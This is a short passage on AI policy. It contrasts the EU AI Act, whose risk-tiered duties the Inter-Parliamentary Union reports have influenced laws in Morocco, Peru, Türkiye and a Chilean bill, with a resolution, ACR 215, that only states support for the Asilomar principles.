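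Foreign parliaments had a different model in the European Union's AI Act. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, reports that the act has influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. A Chilean bill also cites the European rules as its basis. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and attaches duties to each level, so legislators in other countries can adapt its definitions and requirements to their own law, whereas ACR 215 only states support for the Asilomar principles.
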